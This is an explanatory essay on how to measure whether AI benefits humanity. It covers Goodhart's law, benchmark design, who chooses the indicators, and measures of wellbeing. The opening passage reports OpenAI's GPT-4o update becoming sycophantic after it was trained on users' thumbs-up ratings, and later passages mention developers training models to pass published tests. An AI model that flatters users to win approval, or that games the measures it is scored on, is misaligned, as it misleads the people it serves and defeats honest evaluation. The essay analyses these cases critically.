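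According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

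OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged those user trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and stated preferences. It had just added the same kind of evidence to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well in the trials.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers, and it relied on the numbers. It now calls this "the wrong call" and has promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

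This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment and does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should be a better proxy, but it could fail in the same way, since some people may be happy with a flattering model for years.

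### Facebook's meaningful interactions

Facebook had a similar problem with a metric it introduced to improve people's lives. In January 2018, it announced that its News Feed would favour posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal*'s series *The Facebook Files* reported from leaked internal documents that Facebook had begun to score posts by the interactions they drew. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment as many as 30. People comment a lot when they are angry, and Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were moving towards outrage because it spread further. Facebook denied that the change in ranking had caused society's divisions, which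 would be hard to prove either way. But the leaked warnings are good evidence that the metric had started to change what people posted.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with an invented social feed that has four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and wellbeing is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the metric. Total value rises at first and then falls, and it eventually falls whichever two attributes they choose. On this model, if Facebook replaced clicks with meaningful interactions, the improvement couldn't last unless the company also monitored the attributes the metric left out.

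### Famous problems in mathematics

AI companies have used famous unsolved problems as benchmarks and have solved some of the hardest. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call problem-solving a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

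The declaration describes how solving famous problems, once a good proxy for mathematical understanding, lost its link with that goal. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they fit in a textbook. Years of human thought produced both the solution and the understanding. If an AI system supplies the solution directly, the understanding may not follow, which makes this a case of causal Goodhart. The signatories also object that companies rush to announce results without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work.

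Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding cannot work out which questions they need to ask, though some might be content with correct answers alone. On this view, a large supply of proofs that nobody understands would eventually make mathematics less useful as well as less satisfying.

Other mathematicians reply that a solved problem is valuable in itself. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems mainly to gain understanding to those who, like him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. He also recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He failed, but he discovered facts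 about sequences of differences and so understood them much better when he later met them in class, a benefit that an AI proof of the theorem would not have given him.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and that truths can be worth having even if nobody understands them. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan accepts that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of publications. If so, mathematicians turned output into a target well before AI companies did.

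Whether Goodhart's law applies here depends on what a company claims. If it claims to have settled a question, Nguyen's defence succeeds, because a correct proof is the claimed achievement itself rather than a proxy for it. A claim to have advanced human understanding needs more evidence than a proof. An evaluator could check whether other mathematicians have used the method on new problems, or whether a graduate student can learn it from a written account. Those signs might not appear until years after the company announces the result.

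### Protecting an indicator

One remedy is to pair each target with a guardrail indicator, which should get worse if people reach the target in a harmful way. The clinic could report hospital admissions for diabetes alongside its urgent care. It would earn nothing for reducing admissions but would lose its reward if they rose too far. This can work because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show, any gain on a properly designed metric is a real gain if the attributes it omits stay constant. They also admit that this is difficult, since the list of omitted attributes is probably long and partly unknown.

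The level of the guardrail matters too. If the authority had refused to let long-term care fall below its starting level of 98 units, the clinic could not have moved any hours, and the total would have stayed at 118. A limit of 60 would have allowed the total to reach 140. A guardrail also has to be able to block a decision. OpenAI's expert testers were an informal guardrail, and they noticed that something was wrong, but the company had not decided in advance what would happen if they disagreed with the numbers.

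Outsiders can also audit a product with an indicator that its developer has never seen. If a tutor's published score rises but its score on a withheld test does not, the developer may have trained it for the published test. Luck can also produce this gap. In the earlier example with equal variances, a tutor that scored 3 on the first test should average only 1.5 on an equally accurate second test, even if nobody has cheated. If both variances are 1, it will score zero or less about one time in nine. Auditors therefore need a large test or many products before they accuse anyone. A withheld indicator also becomes less useful over time, because each published result helps developers work out what it measures.

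Regularly changing the indicators, known as rotation, limits how long anyone can exploit a particular one. In the table, an authority could have rewarded urgent care until the clinic reached 50 hours and then switched to long-term care. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updates can guarantee improvement if the metric always covers what people currently care about most, the machine wastes nothing, and it doesn't change the world faster than people can react. The last condition is hard to meet in AI. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, so an evaluator who revised the metric annually would have been several versions behind.

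Rotating indicators also makes it harder to compare results over time, and a company that fixed its claim in advance can fairly complain if the test changes. An evaluator can reduce both problems by announcing the dates of the changes beforehand and measuring one outcome, such as deaths, throughout.

Another approach is to stop before the indicator reaches an extreme. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals to limit how hard an AI system optimises its objective. The health authority could similarly pay for urgent care only up to 71 units, so the clinic would have no financial reason to go past 50 hours. This works well if the authority knows roughly where the harm begins, but some benefit is lost if the true optimum is higher.

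It also matters what the evaluator caps. A company that must raise pupils' average score by two points could meet that target if a faulty test gave one pupil in a thousand 2,000 extra points. The evaluator could prevent this by capping each pupil's score, but not by capping the reward for the average. Similarly, in Kwa and colleagues' mathematics, a limit on the reward for each answer prevents the catastrophe, while a limit applied only to the average can make it more likely.

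### Publishing the rules and hiding the questions

Most of these remedies work better if developers know less about the test, but the public needs to know how a company has measured its benefits. If a metric is secret, everyone has to trust whoever runs it, but publishing it in full shows a company exactly what to train for. *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000) describes the same tension in British universities, where making work visible served both to inform people and to control them. The audits were supposed to test academics' performance, but everyone knew they tested how well academics coped with being audited.

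One compromise is to publish what a benchmark measures and how, while an independent body keeps the test items secret. For the crop-disease benchmark, the body would say it is testing whether models recognise diseases in photographs that farmers take themselves. It would publish the list of crops, the rule for choosing farms and the scoring method, but not the photographs. Farmers could then object if the list left out cassava, and companies could not train on the photographs. Each year the body could replace a fifth of the photographs and publish the ones it removed, so anyone could check its past work.

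This would stop the simplest kind of cheating, but companies could still cheat in other ways. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company could save the test photographs, so the body would need to run the model on its own machines or use new photographs every time. A company could also submit many versions and advertise the best. If it submits 50 equally good versions and the test's error has a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer will on average score about 2.2 points above its true level. Limiting the number of submissions would reduce this advantage.

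Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. When all ten models failed every test of avoiding harm on one of ImpactBench's benchmarks, the researchers suspected their own scoring. If the items were secret, outsiders could not investigate a result like that until the body released them. Letting a few critics, including some chosen by the companies, inspect the items in confidence would help.

The compromise does not address attributes that the construct leaves out. A company that knows the test covers disease recognition can neglect advice on pesticides even if it never sees the test photographs. Hidden items therefore need to be combined with guardrails.

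Outcome measures need less secrecy. A developer cannot memorise a death register, so the health authority can safely publish its rule of counting all deaths within 30 days. The clinics could still improve their figures by not registering the sickest patients. To discourage this, the authority could announce that inspectors will compare some clinics' records with a count of everyone who came in, without revealing which clinics until the inspectors arrive.

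## Who counts as humanity and who chooses the indicators

Surprise inspections can stop clinics from hiding deaths, but they can't show whether the health authority was right to choose deaths as the measure. A patient in constant pain might have chosen differently, and so might someone whom the tool sent on a long, needless journey to hospital. A claim to benefit humanity involves three groups: the people whose interests count, the people whom an evaluator asks, and the people who decide what to measure. A company can easily say that everyone counts while asking only its customers and choosing the measures itself.

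### A data centre and its neighbours

Suppose a company builds a data centre beside a town of 10,000 people. It runs an AI assistant for two million users, nearly all of them far away. The assistant saves them time. The neighbours get a few dozen jobs, higher electricity bills, a constant hum and a falling water table. The assistant also takes over work that 4,000 translators in other countries used to do. An evaluator asks all these people whether the project has left them better off, with these invented results:

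| Group | People | Better off |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000,000 | 90% |
| Neighbours | 10,000 | 15% |
| Translators | 4,000 | 5% |
| Everyone | 2,014,000 | 89% |

The users would call the project a triumph, but the neighbours would call it a failure. A survey of everyone would give almost the same result as a survey of users alone, because the neighbours make up only half a percent of the total. Even a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 people would include about five neighbours and two translators, too few to learn anything reliable about either group. The evaluator therefore has to sample each smaller group separately and publish its result separately. Those results would still not settle whether the users' gains outweigh the neighbours' losses.

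It also matters who chooses the indicators, because different groups would choose different ones, all of which could be accurate. The company would probably count hours saved. The town council would measure electricity bills, noise at night and the depth of the wells, and the translators would track their incomes.

Aspen Digital argues that definitions of success in foreign aid tend to reflect funders' values. For example, many countries raised school enrolment to meet global targets, but even before the pandemic more than half of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read and understand a simple text. Parents might have put reading ahead of enrolment if they had chosen the target.

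### The all-affected principle

A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, because someone would first have to decide who votes on that question. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius points out in *O problema da delimitação democrática reconsiderado* that a democratic method is not enough if the wrong group uses it.

A popular answer is the all-affected principle, which says that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. The philosopher Robert Goodin defended an expansive version in a 2007 article, and Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restates it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

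1. Every democracy needs a rule for who belongs to the electorate, and it cannot choose that rule by voting.
2. The rule cannot be arbitrary. Otherwise, a country that gave one person in a thousand the vote would be no less democratic than one that gave it to every adult.
3. People usually draw boundaries by territory or shared history because those who live together tend to affect one another. Territory is only a rough guide to these connections between people's interests, which are what matter.
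4. The electorate should therefore include everyone whose interests the decision affects.
5. Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until someone has made it, so the electorate should include everyone whom any of the options would probably affect.
6. Someone also has to choose the options, so the electorate should include everyone whom any option on any possible agenda would probably affect.

Goodin accepts the startling result, which is that ideally almost everyone in the world would have a vote on almost everything.

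The fifth step answers the objection that nobody can say before the decision who will be affected by it. If the company is choosing between two towns, an evaluator who waits for the decision will talk only to residents of the town that gets the data centre. But the other town misses the jobs and escapes the noise, so the choice affects its residents too. Asking people in both towns beforehand solves the problem as long as the list of sites is fixed.

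The sixth step is harder to accept. The company could have spent its money on something else entirely, so people anywhere might have a stake in the decision. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one but that it defeats the principle's purpose, because it doesn't show people where to draw boundaries. It doesn't identify a second-best option either. If a world vote is impossible, it doesn't follow that a national vote is better than a local one.

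That is a serious objection to using the principle to design electorates, but choosing indicators is an easier task. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) describe a more modest use of the principle, as a warning sign that a decision should be investigated if it harms the important interests of people who have no influence over it. They note that many theorists apply the principle to companies as well as governments, and that influence can mean a right to speak, or a duty on decision makers to review the effects of their decisions. The data centre's neighbours could insist that someone measure the water table, even if they had no vote on how the assistant works.

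Goodin also thinks that including people with no stake is harmless, because they will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, with a million others also allowed to vote. If the million voted at random, one side would typically lead by about 1,000 votes, the square root of a million, so the affected thousand would lose about one time in six even if they all voted the same way. As Lagerspetz points out, people also vote out of prejudice or mistaken self-interest. If each of the million had a 50.1% chance of voting against the affected group, the group would usually lose.

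Giving people influence in proportion to their stake in a decision would reduce this danger, and Angell and Huseby discuss a rule of this kind in *The All Affected Principle*. Another rule, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like, so a neighbour kept awake by the hum could use all of hers on the data centre. Weighting by stake requires someone to measure the stakes first, and the stakes may be what people disagree about.

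*Why the all-affected principle is groundless* goes further and rejects all the usual reasons for thinking that affected people have a right to take part in a decision, such as protecting their interests. Even if that is correct, an evaluator who wants to know whether a project benefited people still needs evidence from the neighbours about what happened to them.

### Four hard cases

**Non-users.** Someone who never uses AI can still benefit from it, like a patient whose nurse relies on the triage tool, or be harmed by it, like the neighbours. Non-users also see AI differently. In a US survey by Anthropic (2026), 70% of people who did not use AI worried that it would lead to job losses, compared with 54% of people who used it every day at work.

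Some workers displaced by AI also use it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a collection of interviews with Claude users, includes an American technical support specialist who said they lost their job because their employer wanted to replace staff with AI. Among freelance creatives, 23% described economic benefits they had already had from AI, and 17% described insecurity they had already felt. Employers may blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway. An evaluator could follow everyone in an occupation, including those who leave it, and compare their incomes with those in a similar occupation that AI has changed less.

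**Future people.** Parents can speak for their children, but Goodin doubts that anyone can speak for distant descendants. At two children per person, someone alive today would have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin's figure of 256 is a slip), and few people could feel a special responsibility for each of them. Goodin prefers to give governments legal duties to future people, with a commissioner who can complain when governments break them. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so the all affected principle does not require us to include them. One reason for thinking so is that today's policies change which people are born. But an evaluator can measure how much groundwater a data centre leaves for future people without knowing who they will be.

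Read literally, "humanity" excludes animals. The data centre might still warm a river and kill its fish, and people disagree about whether that matters in itself or only because people value the fish. *Defining the demos* argues that only agents can take part in democracy and that not everything with interests is an agent. It suggests restricting what a decision may do instead of widening the group that makes it. For example, a maximum temperature for the river would protect the fish without anyone having to vote on their behalf. A company that claims to benefit humanity should say whether such harms count against the claim.

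### Whom each method leaves out

| Method | Who takes part | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| User survey | Users who choose to answer | Non-users, people who gave up on the product, bystanders |
| Representative sample | People who resemble a population in age, sex, education and so on | Foreigners, and all but a handful from any small group |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents, drawn by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it for several days | People who can't spare the time, and everyone outside the area |
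| Expert panel | Specialists | People who know the problem from living with it |
| Elected government | Politicians whom voters can remove | Foreigners, children, and minorities whose side lost |

Which omission matters most depends on the question. A user survey is a sensible way to find out whether a chatbot is annoying. For the data centre, a citizens' assembly from the town could choose indicators after hearing from engineers and users, but it might overlook the translators. Experts could then check whether those indicators are measurable. An elected government has the strongest claim to the final decision because its voters can punish it, though people outside its electorate can't.

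### What AI companies have tried

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Within a week, 80,508 people from 159 countries had taken part in 70 languages. Claude sorted the answers into categories. Anthropic reports that 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it and 67% were positive about AI overall. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (26.7%), ahead of its effects on jobs and the economy (22.3%).

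Although the survey covered many countries, about half of the respondents lived in North America, Western Europe or Oceania, which have less than a tenth of the world's people. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's population but accounted for about 2.5% of the interviews. By a rough calculation, weighting each region by its population would change the overall result only slightly, lowering the share of respondents without a positive view of AI from 33% to about 30%.

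The survey left out people who don't use Claude, and weighting the responses cannot correct for that. Kirchner noted this bias in *AI Use* when the results came out, and Anthropic warns that its respondents had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) still cites the survey when discussing benefits that individuals feel, mentioning a lawyer in India who began reading *Hamlet* and a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother. These stories show that people experience such benefits, but not how common they are among humanity.

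Anthropic's US survey, the Public Record, is better evidence about a population. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in late 2025, and weighted the answers to match the census on state, age, gender, education and race. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 22.3% in the interviews, because survey respondents responded to a list of harms, while interviewees raised their own.

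Some views differ little between heavy users and everyone else. Anthropic found that 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, as did 74% of those who used AI daily both at work and at home. 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, while 43% trusted independent experts.

In early 2025, OpenAI appointed a commission of outsiders to advise on the future of its nonprofit. Over three months, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations, including unions, businesses and religious groups. It says the organisations represent over seven million Americans, but this is true only in a loose sense, since a union can speak for its members without having asked them about AI. The commission acknowledged that "all" too often ends up meaning "some", and that it had begun with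 the communities it knew best.

The commission proposed judging the nonprofit by whether it builds people's capacity, strengthens belonging and gives more people a part in shaping the future. None of these can be measured directly, so someone still has to choose indicators for them. The commission could only advise, so that choice was left to OpenAI.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs a more international exercise called Global Dialogues. In each round, roughly 1,000 people from about 70 countries answer questions about AI and vote on one another's answers. The exercise reaches people an American commission would never contact, and it can describe broad patterns. But a sample of 1,000 that matched the world's population would include about four people from Ghana, which is too few to determine what Ghanaians want.

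In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot and add their own, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, a written set of principles for training a model, and trained an experimental model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The company decided which of the public's principles to keep, and when it released Claude 3 the following year, it said it had adopted one from the research, about respecting disability rights.

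### Settling the result by choosing whom to ask

A developer can decide the outcome of a consultation without altering any answers. The data centre company could send its questions through the assistant, where only users would see them. It could ask the neighbours before they have heard the machines, or offer them a list of concerns that includes traffic but not water. It might do any of this without intending to skew the result, since users are the easiest to reach and staff tend to list the problems they already know about.

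The wording of the questions also matters. Anthropic's interviewer asked people first about their hopes, then about ways of developing AI that would go against their vision or values. Someone who had lost a job to AI could bring it up, as the technical support specialist did, but none of the main questions was about whether AI had harmed them.

One protection is to publish the sampling frame, the list or population from which an evaluator selects people. For the data centre, this might be every household within five kilometres and every account holder. The evaluator would also publish how many people it invited and how many replied. Readers could then see that the translators were missing. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit attached a list of the groups it had reached, but called the list non-exhaustive, so readers cannot tell from it who was left out.

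Evaluators should also report dissent, including results for each group and the reasons people give for rejecting the majority's view, because a search for consensus can hide disagreement. Collective Constitutional AI favoured statements that people on different sides supported, which is sensible for writing shared rules. But in the data centre case, the same approach would exclude a concern that only the neighbours have.

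The most useful protection is the power to add an indicator, because it works even when the company has drawn up a bad list. In the Public Record, people could choose their hopes for AI from 17 options and assess 20 possible harms, but the survey supplied both lists. For the data centre, any group that could show it was plausibly affected might have the right to add one indicator, which the company would have to report.

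Rivals and campaigners could abuse this right by adding dozens of trivial indicators, some of which might show harm by chance. An independent assessor could limit the number of indicators and set the thresholds in advance.

### The case against asking everyone

Consultation can do harm by delaying a useful tool. If the hypothetical triage tool saves nine lives a year, about two more people could die during a three-month consultation before its launch. Companies also update their models often, and may replace a version before the public has finished debating it. But patients want much the same things from every version of a triage tool, so the authority could consult them once, while engineers are still building the first version, and keep the indicators for later ones. It would have reason to consult them again if what the tool does changed substantially.

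The worry about majority prejudice is harder to answer. Suppose migrant farm workers live in a camp next to the data centre, and the townspeople vote not to measure noise there. Even if the vote were fair, the resulting evaluation would be bad. Goodin argues that democracy itself limits what majorities may do, because the reasons for giving everyone a vote are also reasons not to disregard anyone's fundamental interests. On that view, the townspeople may add indicators but may not remove one that protects the camp.

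Somebody then has to judge which interests are fundamental, and that person may be prejudiced too. A small group of experts isn't necessarily safer, since experts can share a prejudice as easily as townspeople can. If the farm workers can add their own indicator, they at least don't have to rely on anyone else's sympathy.

### A goal that some people reject

Asking more people won't resolve every disagreement about what success means. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) organises the company's work under five aims, and few people would object to some of them, such as sharing AI's benefits with everyone. But the company defines another aim, that AI should strengthen democracy and global stability, partly as "Democracies hold the lead in AI". Success on this indicator requires China, where about a sixth of humanity lives, to stay behind.

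Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that powerful AI may remove authoritarian governments' need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that it could also shift the military balance. It says a close race between democracies and China would press companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, whereas a lead of 12 to 24 months would let democracies set the rules and put them in a better position to discuss safety with China. The company says its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party and that it does not want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people.

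*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the paper closer to lobbying than research. It argues that Anthropic wants to weaken cheaper Chinese competitors and win foreign customers. Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends, and a state newspaper has its own reasons to oppose them, but neither side's motives show whether the policies would make people safer.

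*Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, examines a policy essay in which Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. It argues that the ban would apply everywhere if its purpose were the safety of humanity. The paper also describes a US government order of June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to two Claude models. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Although the US government was democratically elected, most of the customers around the world who lost access had no vote in choosing it.

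The disagreement isn't simply between Americans and Chinese. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer. He cites a theoretical model in which adding competitors increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at higher ones. He also warns that tighter chip controls would undermine the safety cooperation Anthropic says it wants. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* also says the United States and China must cooperate to prevent an AI crisis.

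An evaluator can measure something useful without settling this dispute. Anthropic values a democratic lead mainly for the results it expects, including less repression and fewer dangerous releases. The evaluator could measure those results directly, in democracies and elsewhere, by counting people governments detain for what they say, or serious accidents involving AI. If democracies kept their lead but then used AI to watch their own citizens more closely, Anthropic would have reached its target without getting the result it wanted.

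Some governments would reject those indicators too. A government that jails its critics has a reason to oppose counting them, so its objection should not be a veto. Its citizens' views are a separate matter, and they are hard to study where honest answers are risky. Anthropic's user surveys help little here because the company does not offer Claude in mainland China. It is fairest to report the democratic lead separately, as a goal that Anthropic has chosen and others reject, and not to count it as a benefit to humanity.

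## Indicators of human wellbeing

Political repression and serious accidents are bad on almost any account of wellbeing, but many of AI's effects are harder to judge. If someone spends two happy hours every evening talking to a chatbot and sees less of their friends, an evaluator needs some idea of what wellbeing is to say whether that person has benefited.

### What makes a life go well

Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of wellbeing, a division that Derek Parfit popularised in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

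Hedonists hold that a life goes well if it contains much pleasant experience and little unpleasant experience. It is hard to deny that pain is bad for the person who feels it. But Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experience they liked, such as the illusion of making friends or writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. Hedonists reply that people may simply be wary of an unfamiliar machine.

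On the preference account, people do well when they get what they want. This account respects people's judgement, and economists can observe what they choose. But people sometimes want things out of ignorance or compulsion. Some defenders therefore count only what people would want if they were fully informed, but nobody can observe those preferences.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. That would explain why a man whose friends secretly despise him is worse off than he thinks. But someone has to write the list, and they may impose their own tastes on everyone else.

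The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum ask instead what people are able to do and be, which they call capabilities. In Sen's example, a fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat. Sen leaves the choice of capabilities to public debate, while Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, play and the ability to live with and care about others. She argues that a just society must secure a minimum of each. People remain free not to use their capabilities, which partly answers the worry about imposing tastes. But researchers can observe what people do much more easily than what they could have done.

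Suppose Marta, who lives alone, starts spending her evenings with a companion chatbot. She loves it. She used to see friends every week, but now she usually turns them down, and some have stopped asking. Each account suggests a different indicator, with these invented results:

| Account | Indicator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | Average mood out of 10, from questions on her phone at random times | 6.4 | 7.1 |
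| Satisfied preferences | Smallest payment for which she would give up the chatbot for a month | – | $300 |
| Objective goods | Evenings with friends in two months | 8 | 1 |
| Capabilities | People she could ask for help at night | 4 | 1 |

Marta's mood and the $300 point to a benefit, while her evenings and her shortage of helpers point to a loss. All these numbers could be accurate, so a better survey would not settle whether she is better off, and a company that chose its indicator after seeing the results could report whichever it liked. An evaluator can avoid taking sides between accounts of wellbeing by choosing an indicator for each in advance and reporting them all. The indicators will often agree. For example, a patient who survives sepsis because a nurse received a warning is better off on every account. They are most likely to conflict when a product changes what people want or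 whom they spend time with.

### What the common indicators count

| Indicator | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | The market value of what a country produces in a year | Free services, unpaid care, leisure, and who gets the income |
| Consumer surplus | What a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay | Harm to other people, and habits that users regret |
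| Quality-adjusted life year (QALY) | Years of life, each weighted by health from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health) | Most of life apart from health |
| Disability-adjusted life year (DALY) | Years of healthy life lost to early death or disability | The same, and it measures losses, so lower is better |
| WELLBY | One point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year | Losses that people don't notice or have got used to |
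| Flourishing scale | People's ratings of several parts of their lives | Whatever people can't judge about themselves |

GDP is a poor guide to the benefits of a free chatbot. If a family replaces their daughter's tutor with a chatbot that teaches her equally well, the tutor's fees disappear from GDP. GDP can also rise because of misfortune, since it includes spending on repairs after an accident.

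Consumer surplus is an attempt to measure what GDP leaves out. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked US users of generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user. In March 2026 it was $124.50 a month:

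$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from additional users.

The typical user values these tools much less than the average suggests. In March, half of users would have given them up for about $11 a month, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% refused even $500. The calculation uses $500 as the value for each user in that 12%, so they account for almost half of the $124.50 average ($60). The true total could be higher, because some of them might have refused $1,000. It could also be lower, because people may refuse a hypothetical offer more readily than real money.

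A large surplus is good evidence that many people want AI, but the estimate excludes, by design, effects such as addiction, lost expertise and faster scientific discovery. Marta's $300 would count in full, with nothing subtracted for the friends who miss her. Competition can also inflate the figure. A job applicant might refuse $200 to give up AI because rival applicants would keep theirs, even if all of them would be happier without it.

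Health indicators such as quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) reflect how long people live and in what health, which a count of deaths leaves out. Suppose an AI triage tool saves nine babies, who each go on to live 70 years in full health, for a total of 630 QALYs. If it instead saves nine people in their late eighties, who each live four more years with a health weight of 0.6, the total is about 22. Many people think this difference should matter when money is short. Others object that the calculation gives less value to saving someone who is old or disabled.

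### A small gain for a million people

In guidance from 2021, the UK Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

An AI assistant would raise the average life satisfaction of a million people by 0.05 points for a year if one in 20 of them scored one point higher over that year and the rest stayed the same.

0.05 × 1,000,000 × 1 year = 50,000 WELLBYs

50,000 × £13,000 = £650 million

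This would be a large benefit, but a researcher could easily miss it. Let σ be the standard deviation of life satisfaction, n the number of people in each of two equal groups, and δ the true effect. By chance alone, the gap between the groups' averages varies with a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual 5% test, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

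δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² ÷ δ² ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²

If σ is 2, the trial needs 16 × 4 ÷ 0.0025 = 25,600 people per group. Halving the effect would quadruple that number.

With 1,000 people per group, which is large for a psychology study, the trial would find a statistically significant result less than one time in ten. Any significant gain it found would be at least 0.175 points, more than three times the true effect. If it found no difference, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.175 to +0.175. Across a million users, that range extends from a loss worth £2.3 billion to a gain of the same size. A result of "no significant effect on wellbeing" is therefore weak reassurance about a product that a million people use, but it is not a reason to dismiss the product.

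Measuring everyone's wellbeing before the trial as well as after it would reduce the number of participants needed, by 36% if the two scores have a correlation of 0.6. Large AI companies could also recruit enough participants from their own users. But a bigger sample doesn't remove bias. If the unhappiest 1% of the AI group, scoring five points below the average, stopped answering the survey, the group's average would rise by 0.05 even if nobody's wellbeing had improved.

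Researchers can also study outcomes that a product changes more strongly, such as sleep or time with friends. Smaller trials can detect these changes, but the outcomes are only proxies for life satisfaction.

### Comparing one chatbot with another

Researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran one of the first long trials of chatbots and wellbeing, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. They registered their questions in advance, according to a companion paper, *Investigating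 Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues suggest holidays or the season as possible causes. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, and loneliness may have led them to talk longer.

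Following people for longer helps a little to separate cause from effect. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in which lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did tended to become lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. Something else, such as a divorce, could still cause both the chatbot use and the later loneliness.

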